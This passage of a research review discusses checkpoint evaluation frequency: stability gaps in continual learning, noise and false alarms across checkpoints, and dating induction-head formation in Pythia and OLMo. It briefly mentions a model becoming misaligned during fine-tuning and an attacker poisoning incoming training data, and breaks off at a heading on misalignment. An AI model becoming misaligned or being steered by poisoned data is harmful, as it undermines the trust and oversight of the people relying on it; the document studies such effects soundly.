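They also suggest running the tests on a separate processor, using a snapshot of the model while training continues. The interval then depends on how long each test takes. Another option is to test on old training data so that no data has to be set aside. On Split-MiniImagenet, this gave the same min-ACC but overstated the largest drop in accuracy within 100 tests as 79.9 points instead of 64.6.

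Testing often only where trouble is likely uses even less compute. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) tested every 15 steps for the first 30,000 steps of each task and every 250 steps after that. This works well when researchers know in advance when the change will come, as they do with a switch between tasks. It helps less with a behaviour that could appear at any point in a long run.

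### The gap remains when the old data does

The gap doesn't seem to come only from replay storing too few of the old examples. When De Lange and colleagues kept every example on Split-MNIST, the drop was smaller but didn't disappear.

In *The Expanding Scope of the Stability Gap* (2024), Kamath, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues also removed the difference between the tasks. They trained a network on half of a set of photographs, then continued on the full set, which included the first half and new photographs from the same distribution. Accuracy still fell from 89% to 74% on CIFAR-10 and from 65% to 38% on CIFAR-100. It took about 3,500 to 4,500 steps to return consistently above its starting level.

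The halves differed only in that the network had already trained on one of them, typically for 100 passes. Explanations that depend on new classes or a new kind of data therefore can't account for every stability gap. An early explanation of this kind, from Caccia and colleagues, was that new classes disturb the model's representations of similar old ones.

Kamath and colleagues then asked whether the network had to get worse before it could improve. They tested weights along the straight line between those at the start and end of the second stage. Loss stayed low along the whole line, but training took a different route through a region of high loss. The two-weight example has the same property. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), x and y are equal and the old-task loss is zero, but the first training step leaves the line.

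Pusch and colleagues looked for the gap in reinforcement learning, where earlier studies had concentrated on final performance or on tests at task boundaries. Their agents learned to balance a simulated pole in three tasks that had the same physics and rewards but presented observations in different coordinates. The agents kept training on every task they had encountered. For all four algorithms, performance averaged over 50 seeds dropped sharply on an old task after at least one switch, then recovered partly or completely. The drop remained when the researchers stopped resetting the optimizer at each switch.

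Pusch and colleagues also tested the straight lines between checkpoints. Performance stayed high along these lines for two algorithms, but for the other two it fell there as well. A path to the new solution that keeps performance high therefore doesn't always exist, or at least isn't always straight.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy, 2025) attributes the gap to how the optimizer moves the weights, since the gap persists when memory is unlimited. The paper also cites work by Łapacz and colleagues that traced much of the temporary forgetting to a network's final layer. These accounts may be compatible, because an optimizer's steps could cause most of the forgetting through their effect on one layer.

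### Language models that learn a new subject or language

Developers often continue training a finished language model on text from a new field. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, did this with OpenLlama-3B, using 50 billion tokens of medical text. Average accuracy on four sets of medical questions fell during the first 5 billion tokens, then recovered and rose above its starting level. The model's perplexity on medical articles fell steadily throughout, which means it was getting better at predicting medical text even while its accuracy on the questions was falling.

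Guo and colleagues suggest that the early training damaged the model's general ability to follow instructions. The model's accuracy on common-sense questions also fell and recovered, which supports this explanation. But they tested medical accuracy only every 5 billion tokens, so the real low point may have come much earlier and been much deeper. If the model had recovered within 2 billion tokens, they would have seen no dip.

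Because they knew about the dip, they tried a different training plan, with several passes over a smaller, higher-quality set of text mixed to resemble the original training data. Average medical accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.7% with 40% of the original training budget. Better data alone could explain much of that gain, so the result isn't strong evidence that the dip itself was harmful.

Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, trained Llama 2 7B on Basque text for 10,000 steps, with and without some English mixed in. The two versions had similar perplexity on Basque throughout. Their accuracy on Basque questions was similar until about step 3,000, when the version trained with English became more accurate. A researcher who relied on these two measures for the first 2,000 steps would have reported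 that English made no difference.

Elhady and colleagues also tested in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Their test shows the model several short lists, each followed by one item from the list, and the model has to work out the rule, such as choosing the largest number. Without English in the training data, the model's score dropped from 44.7% to nearly zero in the first few steps and recovered to only 20.1% by the end. With English, it finished at 43.4%. Picking an item from each list at random would score about 31%, so the model trained without English probably wasn't just choosing the wrong items, and may often have given answers that weren't in the list.

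Testing only the finished models would have revealed this loss, but not when it happened. Knowing the timing led Elhady and colleagues to a remedy that used less English, which was to include it in only the first 10% of training steps. The model then scored 42.9% on the in-context test and 35.1% on Basque questions, compared with 43.4% and 34.1% when they included English throughout.

How much English helps depends on the model and the language. Llama 3.1 8B finished at 41.2% on the in-context test without English and 42.0% with it, so there was little damage to prevent. When Llama 2 7B was trained on Indonesian, it finished at 30.8% even with English, which is about chance level.

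### A collapse that lasts a few steps

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, found an even faster change in speech recognition. They adapted three Mandarin transcription models to five Chinese dialects, in runs of 391 steps. They measured the character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the length of the correct transcript. It can exceed 100% if a model writes a lot of extra text.

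At the middle of three learning rates, errors on both Mandarin and the dialects rose sharply within the first few steps in all three models. Qwen3-ASR was at its worst around step 3, when it transcribed unrelated sentences as repetitions of the Chinese words for "today", "tomorrow" and "only", with an error rate of 200% on some of them. It was recovering by step 10 and later learned the dialects normally. FireRed-LLM also recovered, but MiMo-Audio never did.

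The loss gave little sign of how severe the collapse was, probably because it measures how well a model predicts each character when the previous ones are correct. When transcribing, the model has to continue from its own output, so an early mistake can cause more errors in the rest of the sentence. The loss was still useful for identifying runs that never recovered. At the highest learning rate, all the models failed this way, and their final loss was more than twice that of the successful runs.

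Testing the models before training and then every 50 steps could easily have missed the collapse in both models that recovered. Recording the loss at every step wouldn't have helped much, so what was measured mattered as much as how often.

### Does a dip matter if the model recovers?

Those who favor testing only the finished model could object that a temporary dip does no harm unless someone uses the model, copies it or stops training during the dip. This objection applies to much of the evidence above, including the garbled early transcripts from Qwen3-ASR.

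Some models, however, serve users while they learn. In *Overcoming the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, Harun and Kanan (2024) call the gap a major obstacle to keeping deployed models up to date. De Lange and colleagues add that an attacker who controls the incoming data could cause a drop on purpose. According to Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, developers respond to the risk by updating their models less often or retraining them from scratch, which is expensive.

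Losing old skills isn't always bad, even in a live system. Harun and Kanan describe how the food-delivery company Grubhub continually updated a model on new data. Its customers' preferences changed so quickly that forgetting the old ones was desirable. Other companies could protect their users by updating a copy of the model and releasing it only after it recovers, but they would have to know that the dip exists and roughly how long it lasts.

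Stopping too early is a more common danger, since every training run has a budget. In Kamath and colleagues' experiments, accuracy still hadn't consistently returned to its old level after 2,000 steps. A developer who stopped there might conclude that doubling the data had made the model worse. Similarly, training OpenLlama-3B on only 5 billion medical tokens would have left it worse at medical questions. A checkpoint saved during the dip would also be a misleading starting point for another experiment.

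The objection would be much weaker if the dip caused lasting damage, and *STABLE* (2026) argues that it often does. The paper introduces an optimizer that restrains the weights more strongly just after a task switch, and reports substantially less forgetting as a result. In *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) start with the old training objective and gradually replace it with the new one. This reduced the temporary collapse after a switch and improved performance on the new task. But both methods change the whole early course of training, so the benefit may not come from removing the dip.

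Wang and colleagues tested the link between early collapse and lasting forgetting more directly. They let one copy of a model train normally through its collapse, then used scaled-down versions of that copy's later updates to guide a second copy around it. The second copy avoided the early spike in errors, but its Mandarin still got worse later and approached the first copy's level. They used only one seed, with two models, so the result may not be general. It does show that lasting forgetting can occur without an early collapse. Raising the learning rate gradually at the start also reduced the spike in some runs, but final error rates were about the same.

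De Lange and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between the steepness of the initial drop and the amount of forgetting at the ends of tasks. The correlation was 0.86 on Split-MNIST, 0.61 on Split-MiniImagenet and −0.37 on Split-CIFAR10.

A developer who releases only finished models can thus ignore many of these dips if the run is long enough for the model to recover, but they matter to a researcher who claims that a method prevents forgetting. In the Split-CIFAR10 runs with replay, accuracy on each old task fell to zero at some point with every seed. Replay therefore didn't stop the model from forgetting those tasks, though it may have helped the model relearn them.

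## The case that frequent measurement finds effects that are not there

If a researcher compares two models at each of 500 training steps, some comparisons will show a gap by chance even if the two training conditions have the same effect. Sceptics of frequent testing worry that researchers who use it find more real effects only by accepting more false ones. They are most suspicious of a difference that appears at only one or two checkpoints, which is also the kind that sparse testing is most likely to miss.

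### The arithmetic of repeated looks

Researchers usually call a difference significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one that large no more than 5% of the time. If there is no real difference and a researcher makes N independent comparisons:

Probability of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95^N

This gives 5% for one comparison, 64% for 20 and 99.4% for 100. A researcher who plots both curves and tests only the widest gap still has this problem, because finding that gap meant comparing all of them.

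The minimum accuracy that De Lange and colleagues used has the same weakness, but chance can explain only a small part of the 18-point difference they found on Split-MNIST between testing at every step and testing every 100 steps. If a network's true accuracy on an old task were a constant 91%, and each test used 1,000 images, the lowest of 500 independent readings would typically be nearly 3 points below the true value.

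### Why false alarms come in runs

Test results from neighbouring checkpoints aren't independent. Each checkpoint starts from the weights of the one before, and researchers usually test both on the same questions. A model that happens to do well on those questions at step 1,000 will probably still do well at step 1,010.

As an extreme example, suppose 20 tests fall into four groups of five, with luck identical within each group and independent between groups. There are only four independent chances of a false alarm, so the probability of at least one falls from 64% to 19%. But each false alarm lasts for five tests in a row, which looks like a sustained effect. A researcher who assumed that all 20 tests were independent would put the odds of five successive significant gaps in the same direction at about one in three million.

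Testing more often within a single fluctuation adds few false alarms but makes each one look more convincing. For the same reason, requiring a gap to last for three tests gives little protection when all three fall within the same fluctuation.

### How much scores vary between checkpoints

Whether a gap is surprising depends on how much scores vary without any change in the training conditions. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured this at the Allen Institute for AI. They defined a benchmark's noise using the scores of the last n checkpoints in a run:

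Noise = standard deviation of the scores ÷ average score

They chose this measure partly because it needs no extra training runs. To check it, they trained 20 models with about 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting weights and ten with the training data in different orders. If a benchmark's scores varied more between late checkpoints, they also tended to vary more between these runs. The measure accounted for 82% of the differences between benchmarks in noise from starting weights and 86% in noise from data order. It is therefore a good guide to which benchmarks are noisy, though the different kinds of noise may differ in size.

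For the OLMo 2 family of language models, they used the last 30 checkpoints, spaced 1,000 steps apart. These are some of the results, as a percentage of the average score:

| Benchmark | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.3% | 5.3% | 2.4% |
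| MBPP (short programs) | 25.1% | 7.5% | 4.7% |

A low average score inflates these percentages. If a small model solves 4% of the problems, a change of one percentage point is a quarter of its score.

Suppose two identical training conditions both score about 50% on a benchmark, and each score has a standard deviation of 1 point, or 2% of the score. The gap between them then has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Over 20 independent comparisons, the largest gap would exceed 3 points about half the time, and anyone who attributed that gap to a dataset would be mistaking noise for an effect.

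Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, found similar variation in seven models trained on Japanese, English and computer code. Scores fluctuated throughout training in all nine task categories except translation. Over the last fifth of the largest model's checkpoints, the overall score had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and the multiple-choice score had one of 2.9 points. Individual answers often switched between right and wrong late in training. This supports the suspicion that checkpoint noise caused some of the "forgotten" mathematics answers Li and colleagues counted.

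Nishida and colleagues found that larger models weren't consistently steadier, although noise in mathematics and coding fell with size in the OLMo models. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Nishida and colleagues measured the change in score between successive checkpoints without dividing by the average. A rising average therefore could not make the larger models look steadier.

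Estimating the noise takes many checkpoints. On HellaSwag, Heineman and colleagues found that estimates from five checkpoints came within 20% of the 30-checkpoint estimate only 39% of the time. Estimates from 20 checkpoints did so 97% of the time, but this overstates their reliability because the 20 were drawn from the same 30.

### What averaging removes

An obvious remedy is to average the scores of several neighbouring checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues tested this for choosing a large model's training data by comparing small models. They counted how often small models ranked two datasets in the same order as larger models did. On an average of 30 benchmarks, scored by the probability the models gave to the correct answers, the order matched for 68.9% of pairs using only the final checkpoints and 71.3% after averaging the last five. The gains on single benchmarks were all below two points,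 and a few results got slightly worse.

At almost every step of training, averaged scores also predicted the models' final ranking better than single-checkpoint scores did. This is evidence that some of the differences between models at single checkpoints were temporary or due to chance.

Another method is to average the weights of several checkpoints and test the resulting model. *MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used it because training curves crossed too often to show which training data worked better. The paper distinguishes noise in the weights, which depends on when the checkpoint was saved, from noise in the test, such as luck in which answer the model generates. Sampling more answers from the same checkpoint reduces only the noise in the test.

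If the errors in N checkpoints' weights were independent, averaging the weights would divide the standard deviation of the error by the square root of N. The actual benefit can be smaller. In Nishida and colleagues' largest model, averaging weights reduced the standard deviation of the overall score from 0.6 points to about 0.4. With independent errors, averaging only five checkpoints would have reduced it to below 0.3. Correlated errors could explain the difference, but so could real improvement during that part of the run, which averaging shouldn't remove.

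Averaging can also hide real effects. Suppose accuracy drops by 20 points at one checkpoint and recovers by the next. A running average of five scores turns this into a 4-point drop that lasts for five checkpoints. Wang and colleagues judged their method mainly by how consistently later checkpoints outscored earlier ones. By that measure, weight averaging made 13 of 14 benchmarks steadier, with MMLU the exception. But every fall in the score counts as noise by this standard, so a method that erased a real stability gap would count as an improvement.

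### Peaks that lasted one checkpoint

Some sharp changes in a dense curve come from a single unusual checkpoint. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) looked for abrupt changes in the text that Pythia models generate. They gave each checkpoint very short prompts, such as "I", "?" or nothing, and collected 1,536 outputs per prompt. They measured how easily an ideal observer could tell which of two neighbouring checkpoints had produced a given output. The score runs from 0, where the observer could only guess, to 1, where the observer would always be right.

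The scores peaked clearly near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. At each peak, the output changed greatly at one checkpoint and returned almost to its earlier state at the next, although the peaks looked like shifts from one kind of behaviour to another.

Comparing the checkpoints on either side of the suspicious one distinguishes an outlier from a lasting change. If the odd checkpoint is at step 20,000, the results should look like this:

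| Checkpoints compared | Lasting change | Single outlier |
|---|---|---|
| 19,000 and 20,000 | Different | Different |
| 20,000 and 21,000 | Similar | Different |
| 19,000 and 21,000 | Different | Similar |

Arnold and colleagues made this comparison and concluded that the peaks were outliers. Sampling noise is unlikely to have caused them because the error bars for individual prompts were almost negligible. The saved models did produce unusual text, so collecting more outputs from them would only have confirmed the peaks.

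It's less clear what made those checkpoints unusual. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, a single outlier could reflect a real change that lasted anywhere from one step to almost 2,000. Some of the model's layers also changed quickly near the same steps, but Arnold and colleagues leave open whether those changes are connected to the outliers. When they compared groups of six checkpoints instead of single ones, the outliers had much less influence, though a peak near step 80,000 remained. So the outliers aren't evidence of lasting transitions, but they could still be real but brief changes.

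A single outlier may also account for much of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's MMLU noise, which was higher than the smaller or larger model's. When Heineman and colleagues estimated that noise from random sets of five checkpoints, 83% of the estimates fell within a very loose margin of the figure from all 30. A random set of five has an 83% chance of leaving out any particular checkpoint of the 30. The two percentages would match if estimates fell outside the margin only when they included one extreme score, but the match doesn't prove that this happened.

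### When reloading brings back a different model

An apparent change can also come from the software that saves and loads checkpoints. In *Checkpoint Reload Explains Most of the Measured State Gap*, Han and Qu (2026) studied a model that keeps a table of internal states, which are its running summaries of each data sequence. After training, the model has to rebuild these states from scratch. Han and Qu wanted to know how much the rebuilt states differed from the stored ones.

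The gap was large at first, but the two sets of states came from different checkpoints. The table came from the run's last weights. The training program had then reloaded the earlier checkpoint with the best validation score and rebuilt the states from it. This common practice is called early stopping, and the program normally discards the last weights.

Han and Qu saved the last weights before the reload and rebuilt the states with those instead. The average distance between the two sets of states fell by 91% in one run and 90% in the other. Reloading had therefore changed the measurement because it substituted a different model. Saving and loading the same weights had no visible effect, since the two sets agreed to numerical precision at the first position where they should match exactly.

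The distance in that result is between the overall distributions of states. When Han and Qu compared the states item by item, the typical error fell by only about 60%, from 0.36 to 0.14 in one run and from 0.43 to 0.16 in the other. They don't know what causes the rest of the gap. The study covers only two runs on one artificial dataset, and both had prediction errors well above the published figure. Reloading may therefore matter less elsewhere.

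The same mistake could easily affect a training curve. If a program tests the current weights throughout a run and then reloads the best checkpoint for the last test, the curve may jump at the end even though nothing happened in training. Recording which step's weights produced each score would expose the error.

### How nearly identical runs drift apart

Even two correctly labelled checkpoints from the same step can differ for trivial reasons. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, made two copies of a small language model at step 2,000 of its training and changed the weights of one slightly, by a nominal 0.00001. They then trained both copies on the same data in the same order. After 200 steps, the copies had almost the same loss, but their most likely next token differed 35.7% of the time and their answers differed on 16.2% of benchmark questions.

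On 200 questions from PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the two copies gave different answers to 28, but both scored 56%. Each question has two options, so each copy must have been right on 14 of the 28. That even split was partly luck. If each copy were equally likely to be the one that was right on each of those questions, their scores would typically differ by 2 or 3 points. A researcher could mistake a gap of that size for the effect of a training condition.

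The timing of the change mattered a lot. When Liu and colleagues made the same change at step 4,000, none of the 200 PIQA answers differed. Two more seeds also had sensitive and stable periods, but at different steps. A larger model, OLMo-1B, was less sensitive overall, with about 2.3% next-token disagreement and average accuracy changes below 0.75 points.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, may explain much of this. Across ten checkpoints from one run, it correlated at 0.98 with how far the copies' updates later diverged, compared with 0.64 for the sensitivity score that Liu and colleagues designed. Training programs often lower the learning rate towards the end, so a noise estimate from the last checkpoints may be too low for comparisons made earlier in training.

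Small changes to the optimizer's running averages had about as much effect as changes to the weights. A run that resumes from a checkpoint with slightly rounded averages could therefore give different answers from an uninterrupted run, although reloading a model just for testing does no harm.

Changing the order of the data separated the copies further than a single small change did, because it added new differences at every step. Models trained on two different datasets also see different data at every step. To find out how much of the gap between them comes from the datasets themselves, researchers can train two models on the same dataset in different orders and see how much those differ.

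### Why a wider interval is the wrong remedy

Testing less often produces fewer false alarms. Going from 20 independent comparisons to two lowers the chance of at least one false alarm from 64% to 10%. But each remaining score is as noisy as before, and the researcher knows less about when any change happened.

Infrequent measurement may even make outliers harder to recognise. A researcher who evaluated the Pythia model only every 20,000 steps could have tested all three of Arnold and colleagues' unusual checkpoints and had no nearby checkpoints to compare them with.

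A stricter threshold controls false alarms without discarding any tests. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each must be significant at the 0.25% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, even if the tests are correlated. However, a gap must then be about 3.0 standard errors wide instead of 2.0 to count as significant, so small, brief effects are easier to miss. The correction is also stricter than necessary when neighbouring tests nearly duplicate each other.

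To set a threshold that takes the correlation into account, a researcher can train several models under the same condition with different seeds and record the largest gap between each pair of curves. A gap between two different conditions is interesting only if it is larger than nearly all of these. Ten runs give 45 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent because they share runs.

A team that tests frequently can also answer the questions it would have answered with sparse tests. Dividing 1,000 graded answers among 20 checkpoints makes each score less precise, but the average over all 20 still has a standard error of only 1.6 points if the answers are independent. The team can use that average to judge whether one condition was better overall, and treat the individual scores as clues to when the difference arose.

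Those clues need confirmation on fresh runs. If the first pair of runs suggests a gap at step 20, the researcher can decide in advance to compare the new runs only at that step. That leaves one comparison, so the threshold can go back to 5%.

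## Whether two changes happened together or one after the other

Fresh runs can confirm that two changes are real without showing which came first. If both first appear at the same checkpoint, they may be two signs of one event or separate events hundreds of steps apart. The order matters when someone claims that one change caused the other, because a cause has to come before its effect. For example, a model may learn its fine-tuning task and become misaligned at about the same time.

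Much of the research on this problem concerns induction heads. An attention head is a part of a transformer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Harry Potter" has appeared once and the text reaches "Harry" again, the induction head makes "Potter" more likely. It usually depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which stores information about the preceding token in each token's representation. The induction head can then find the token that followed "Harry" last time and copy it.

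Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads form abruptly. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) describes their finding as the heads appearing, in-context learning suddenly improving, and the loss curve showing a bump, all at once. Researchers often call this a phase transition, a term that suggests a single event.

### What the public checkpoints leave out

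Olsson and colleagues placed the transition between about 1 and 3 billion tokens. Pythia has no public checkpoint between step 512 (about 1.1 billion tokens) and step 1,000 (about 2.1 billion). Two changes that first show at step 1,000 could therefore have happened almost 488 steps apart, in either order.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, considered Pythia the only public model family with checkpoints early enough for their purposes. OLMo's first checkpoint is at step 1,000, which they put at 4 billion tokens, probably after induction heads have formed.

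Xu's results make this less certain. In OLMo 1B, the model Xu tested, step 1,000 comes after only 2 billion tokens, and Xu dates the induction circuit (the group of heads that performs induction) to 23 billion. But Xu counted a head only if it attended to the right token more than 50 times as strongly as to the others, so weaker induction heads may well have formed earlier. A related model, OLMoE, already had the circuit by 20 billion tokens, but it has no earlier public checkpoints that could show when the circuit formed.

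### Between steps 512 and 1,000

The gap in Pythia's checkpoints limited what Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, could conclude about previous-token heads. Li wanted to know whether a pattern in a head's weights appears before the head's behaviour does. Pythia encodes a token's position by rotating parts of the vectors that its heads compare, and a head can use these rotations to tell "before" from "after". Li ranked the heads by how well their weights were suited to this, using 22 checkpoints from each of two models, one with 160 million parameters and the other with 410 million.

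The head that would end up as the main previous-token head changed in almost the same way in both models:

| Measurement | Step 512 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token score (maximum 1) | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| Percentile among all heads for the weight pattern | 3rd to 4th | 90th to 99th |

Li concludes that at this resolution "neither leads". If the weight pattern had appeared at step 550 and the behaviour had followed at step 900, the two checkpoints could look the same as if the behaviour had come first. The second model can't show which came first either, because its checkpoints have the same gap.

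Li's abstract goes further and claims that the pattern emerges with the behaviour, "not before it". The readings at step 512 give this some support, because the previous-token score had already risen from 0.01 to 0.37 while the head still ranked near the bottom for the weight pattern. The behaviour therefore seems to have started first, but nobody can tell which change finished first. Rank is also a crude measure when all the heads are nearly alike, as they were early in training. Even by the end, the pattern's share of the relevant weights in this head had grown only from 0.500 to 0.578.

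The order of events is much easier to establish when one change is slower. The median of a related measure of rotation, taken across all the heads in each model, fell from 0.61 to about 0.40 in one model and 0.45 in the other. This decline took roughly a hundred times as much training as the previous-token head needed to form. Many checkpoints fall within that period, so Li could show that most of the decline came after the head had formed.

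Li identified the previous-token head in the finished model and traced it back through training. This can mislead if different heads did the same job earlier. Xu compared the induction circuit when it first formed with the final one and found that only about a third of the heads that appeared in either circuit appeared in both. Following only the final heads could therefore make induction seem to arrive later than it did.

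### When one checkpoint settles the order

Widely spaced checkpoints can still show the order of two changes if one checkpoint happens to fall between them. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in Pythia-6.9B at step 512. Given prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", the model did no better than chance at preferring "are" to "is". But a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state, could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural. A probe that had only the words of the prompt stayed near chance.

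The information was therefore in the model before the model could express it. That checkpoint doesn't show how long the delay lasted, and He and colleagues list checkpoint density among the study's limits. A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model was using the information. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) advise caution about drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

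He and colleagues trace part of the delay to the readout, the matrix that turns the model's last internal state into a score for every possible next token. The readout also has to be trained. When they decoded Pythia-1B's internal states from step 256 with the readout from step 1,000, the loss fell by 1.50 nats (the usual unit of loss), a large improvement.

In the Pythia models, the readout changed most between about steps 512 and 1,600, which overlaps with the formation of induction heads. An improving readout could therefore make several abilities appear together in a model's answers, even if the internal states had acquired them at different times. Li's previous-token scores avoid this problem because they are computed from attention rather than from the model's answers.

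He and colleagues also trained small models to find out what sets the readout's timing. In the baseline run, the features they tracked in the readout typically peaked at step 64. Quadrupling the readout's learning rate moved the peak to step 32, and dividing it by four moved the peak to step 128. Halving the warmup, the opening period in which the learning rate rises, made no difference.

This last result is a weak null. The checkpoints on either side of step 64 were at steps 32 and 128, so a peak recorded at step 64 could have been anywhere between them. If the learning rate rises linearly, halving the warmup doubles the learning rate at each early step. Since a fourfold increase moved the peak by one checkpoint, a doubling might move it by about half a checkpoint interval, which would be easy to miss. He and colleagues sensibly claim only that the timing didn't change "on our checkpoint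 grid".

Xu had checkpoints between the formation of the induction circuit and the spread of attention sinks, which researchers sometimes treat as one transition. An attention sink is a head that attends mostly to the first token, whatever the text. In OLMo 1B, the induction circuit had formed by 23 billion tokens. Sinks made up 7% of the heads at 117 billion tokens and 70% at 264 billion, so Xu is right to call the changes "two transitions, not one".

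Xu also describes the rise in sinks as sharp, which is harder to judge because the two readings are 70,000 steps apart. A steady climb between them would have given the same readings. According to Aoyama and colleagues, OLMo's developers publish a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so someone could probably settle this without new training.

It is less clear whether the first sinks appeared before or after the induction circuit. Xu reports a first sink in OLMo 1B at 10 billion tokens, before the induction circuit, but no head counted as a sink at 52 billion. In OLMoE, the first sinks and the induction circuit were both present at the earliest public checkpoint. It is therefore safe to say only that the induction circuit formed before half the heads had become sinks.

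Xu also proposes an early sign that a head will become an induction head, based on how many independent directions its output varies in. For every final induction head in the sample, this measure was high "at or before" the checkpoint at which the head first qualified. Xu describes the signal as preceding formation, but "at or before" also counts ties, where both changes first appeared at the same checkpoint, and a tie doesn't show that the signal came first.

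### What denser checkpoints showed

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, retrained Pythia-14M, the smallest model in the family, to see what happens between the public checkpoints. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. Their run used a different data order and different hardware, so it wasn't an exact repeat of the public one. It can show how induction heads form in such a model, but not what happened between steps 512 and 1,000 of the original run.

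Lee and colleagues compared the usual induction score, which rises as a head learns to attend to the right earlier token, with a measure of influence between tokens. To measure influence, they varied the weights slightly around each checkpoint and recorded whether the losses on repeated tokens in different sequences rose and fell together. When induction heads formed, this influence rose suddenly, peaked and then settled. It stayed low for tokens that weren't repeats.

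Even with checkpoints 100 steps apart, the order isn't clear. Lee and colleagues say in the text that the induction score began to rise "right before" the influence did, but in the caption to their graph they say that the two rose together. If the first signs of the two rises came at neighbouring checkpoints, the real delay could be anything from almost nothing to almost 200 steps. Noise could also create a false delay. A small rise is harder to spot in a noisy measurement, so the noisier of two simultaneous changes will tend to look later.

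Aoyama and colleagues used even closer spacing at the start of training. They saved 30 checkpoints within 1 billion tokens, about the amount that passes in Pythia's gap. The interval grew from 250,000 tokens at the beginning to 100 million at the end. They tested the models on random sequences that repeated themselves, using four measures of induction:

- how strongly a head attends to the right earlier token
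- how much the head's output raises the score of the right next token
- where the right token ranks among all possible next tokens
- how often the right token ranks first, which is the model's accuracy

In their example, a model with 125 million parameters, all four changed abruptly at around the same time. Accuracy rose slightly later than the rest, but they don't establish an order among the other three.

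The delay in accuracy may come from all-or-nothing scoring, like the jumps that Schaeffer and colleagues studied, rather than from a separate event in the model. As Aoyama and colleagues point out, accuracy stays the same even if the correct token climbs from last place out of 50,257 to second.

Aoyama and colleagues also fitted an equation for when each measure starts to rise, using 35 models. For attention to the right token, it is:

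Steps before the rise ≈ e^13.26 ÷ (B^0.369 × C^0.616)

Here B is the number of sequences per training step and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. The size of the model made no significant difference. The example model trained on 16 sequences of 128 tokens per step, and Pythia on 1,024 sequences of 2,048. With those settings, the four equations give roughly these starting points:

| Measure | Example model | Pythia |
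|---|---|---|
| Rank of the right token | 18 million tokens | Step 320 |
| Attention to the right token | 21 million tokens | Step 410 |
| Head's effect on the right token's score | 25 million tokens | Step 430 |
| Accuracy | 99 million tokens | Step 450 |

These starting points are estimates from a fit, so small differences between them mean little. The example model's checkpoints were 10 million tokens apart at that stage, too far apart to separate the first three starting points reliably, but the estimates suggest that accuracy followed several checkpoints later. In Pythia, all four starting points would fall between the public checkpoints at steps 256 and 512, which would hide even the delay in accuracy.

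The equations also fit Li's finding that previous-token behaviour was already under way at step 512. The changes seem to begin in one interval between Pythia checkpoints and mostly finish in the next. Researchers could therefore assign the same change to different intervals, depending on whether they date it by its start or its halfway point.

### Testing for a cause

If checkpoints are far apart, the fact that two changes appear at the same checkpoint is not evidence for or against one causing the other. Knowing which change came first would help but wouldn't settle the question, because a third change, such as an improvement in the readout, could produce both at different speeds.

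The order of two changes is more useful for ruling out a cause than for establishing one. OLMo 1B formed its induction circuit long before most of its heads became sinks, so induction can't depend on having that many sinks. To show that one change causes another, researchers usually have to intervene in training or in the model.

Li removed the part of one previous-token head's weights that uses rotation to distinguish directions in the finished Pythia-410m. The model's loss on repeated sequences rose from 0.52 to 2.24, so the finished model relied on that part.

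Li then trained small two-layer models on a task that requires induction, with a penalty that kept this part of the weights at zero. All five runs still learned the task, though they took about 1.4 times as long. The heads learned to attend to the previous token in another way. So the weight pattern speeds up learning but isn't essential, at least in models this small. More checkpoints from ordinary runs couldn't have shown this, because nothing in those runs stops the heads from using the pattern.

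Lee and colleagues changed the timing of the training signal instead. They trained a model with 3 million parameters and gave tokens in repeated patterns four times their usual weight in the loss, for 500 steps at a time. Each run had the same starting weights and data order as a run without the extra weighting, in which induction heads formed around step 7,000.

Extra weight during the first 500 steps, or from step 1,000, delayed the induction heads or stopped them from forming stably. Extra weight from step 2,000 made little difference to when they formed. From step 4,000 or 5,000, it made them form sooner, and in one case they had formed by about step 5,000. The same training signal could therefore help or hinder depending on when the model received it, which supports the idea that something else has to develop earlier in training before induction heads can form.

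Lee and colleagues attribute all the differences between these runs to the timing of the extra weight. That claim is probably too strong, since they don't report repeating the experiment with other seeds. Liu and colleagues found that a tiny change to the weights can make two otherwise identical runs diverge, and quadrupling part of the loss for 500 steps is a much bigger disturbance. A useful control would be to give the same extra weight to randomly chosen tokens. If that also shifted the formation of induction heads by a thousand steps or more, the repeated patterns might not be what mattered.

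## When misalignment appears during fine-tuning

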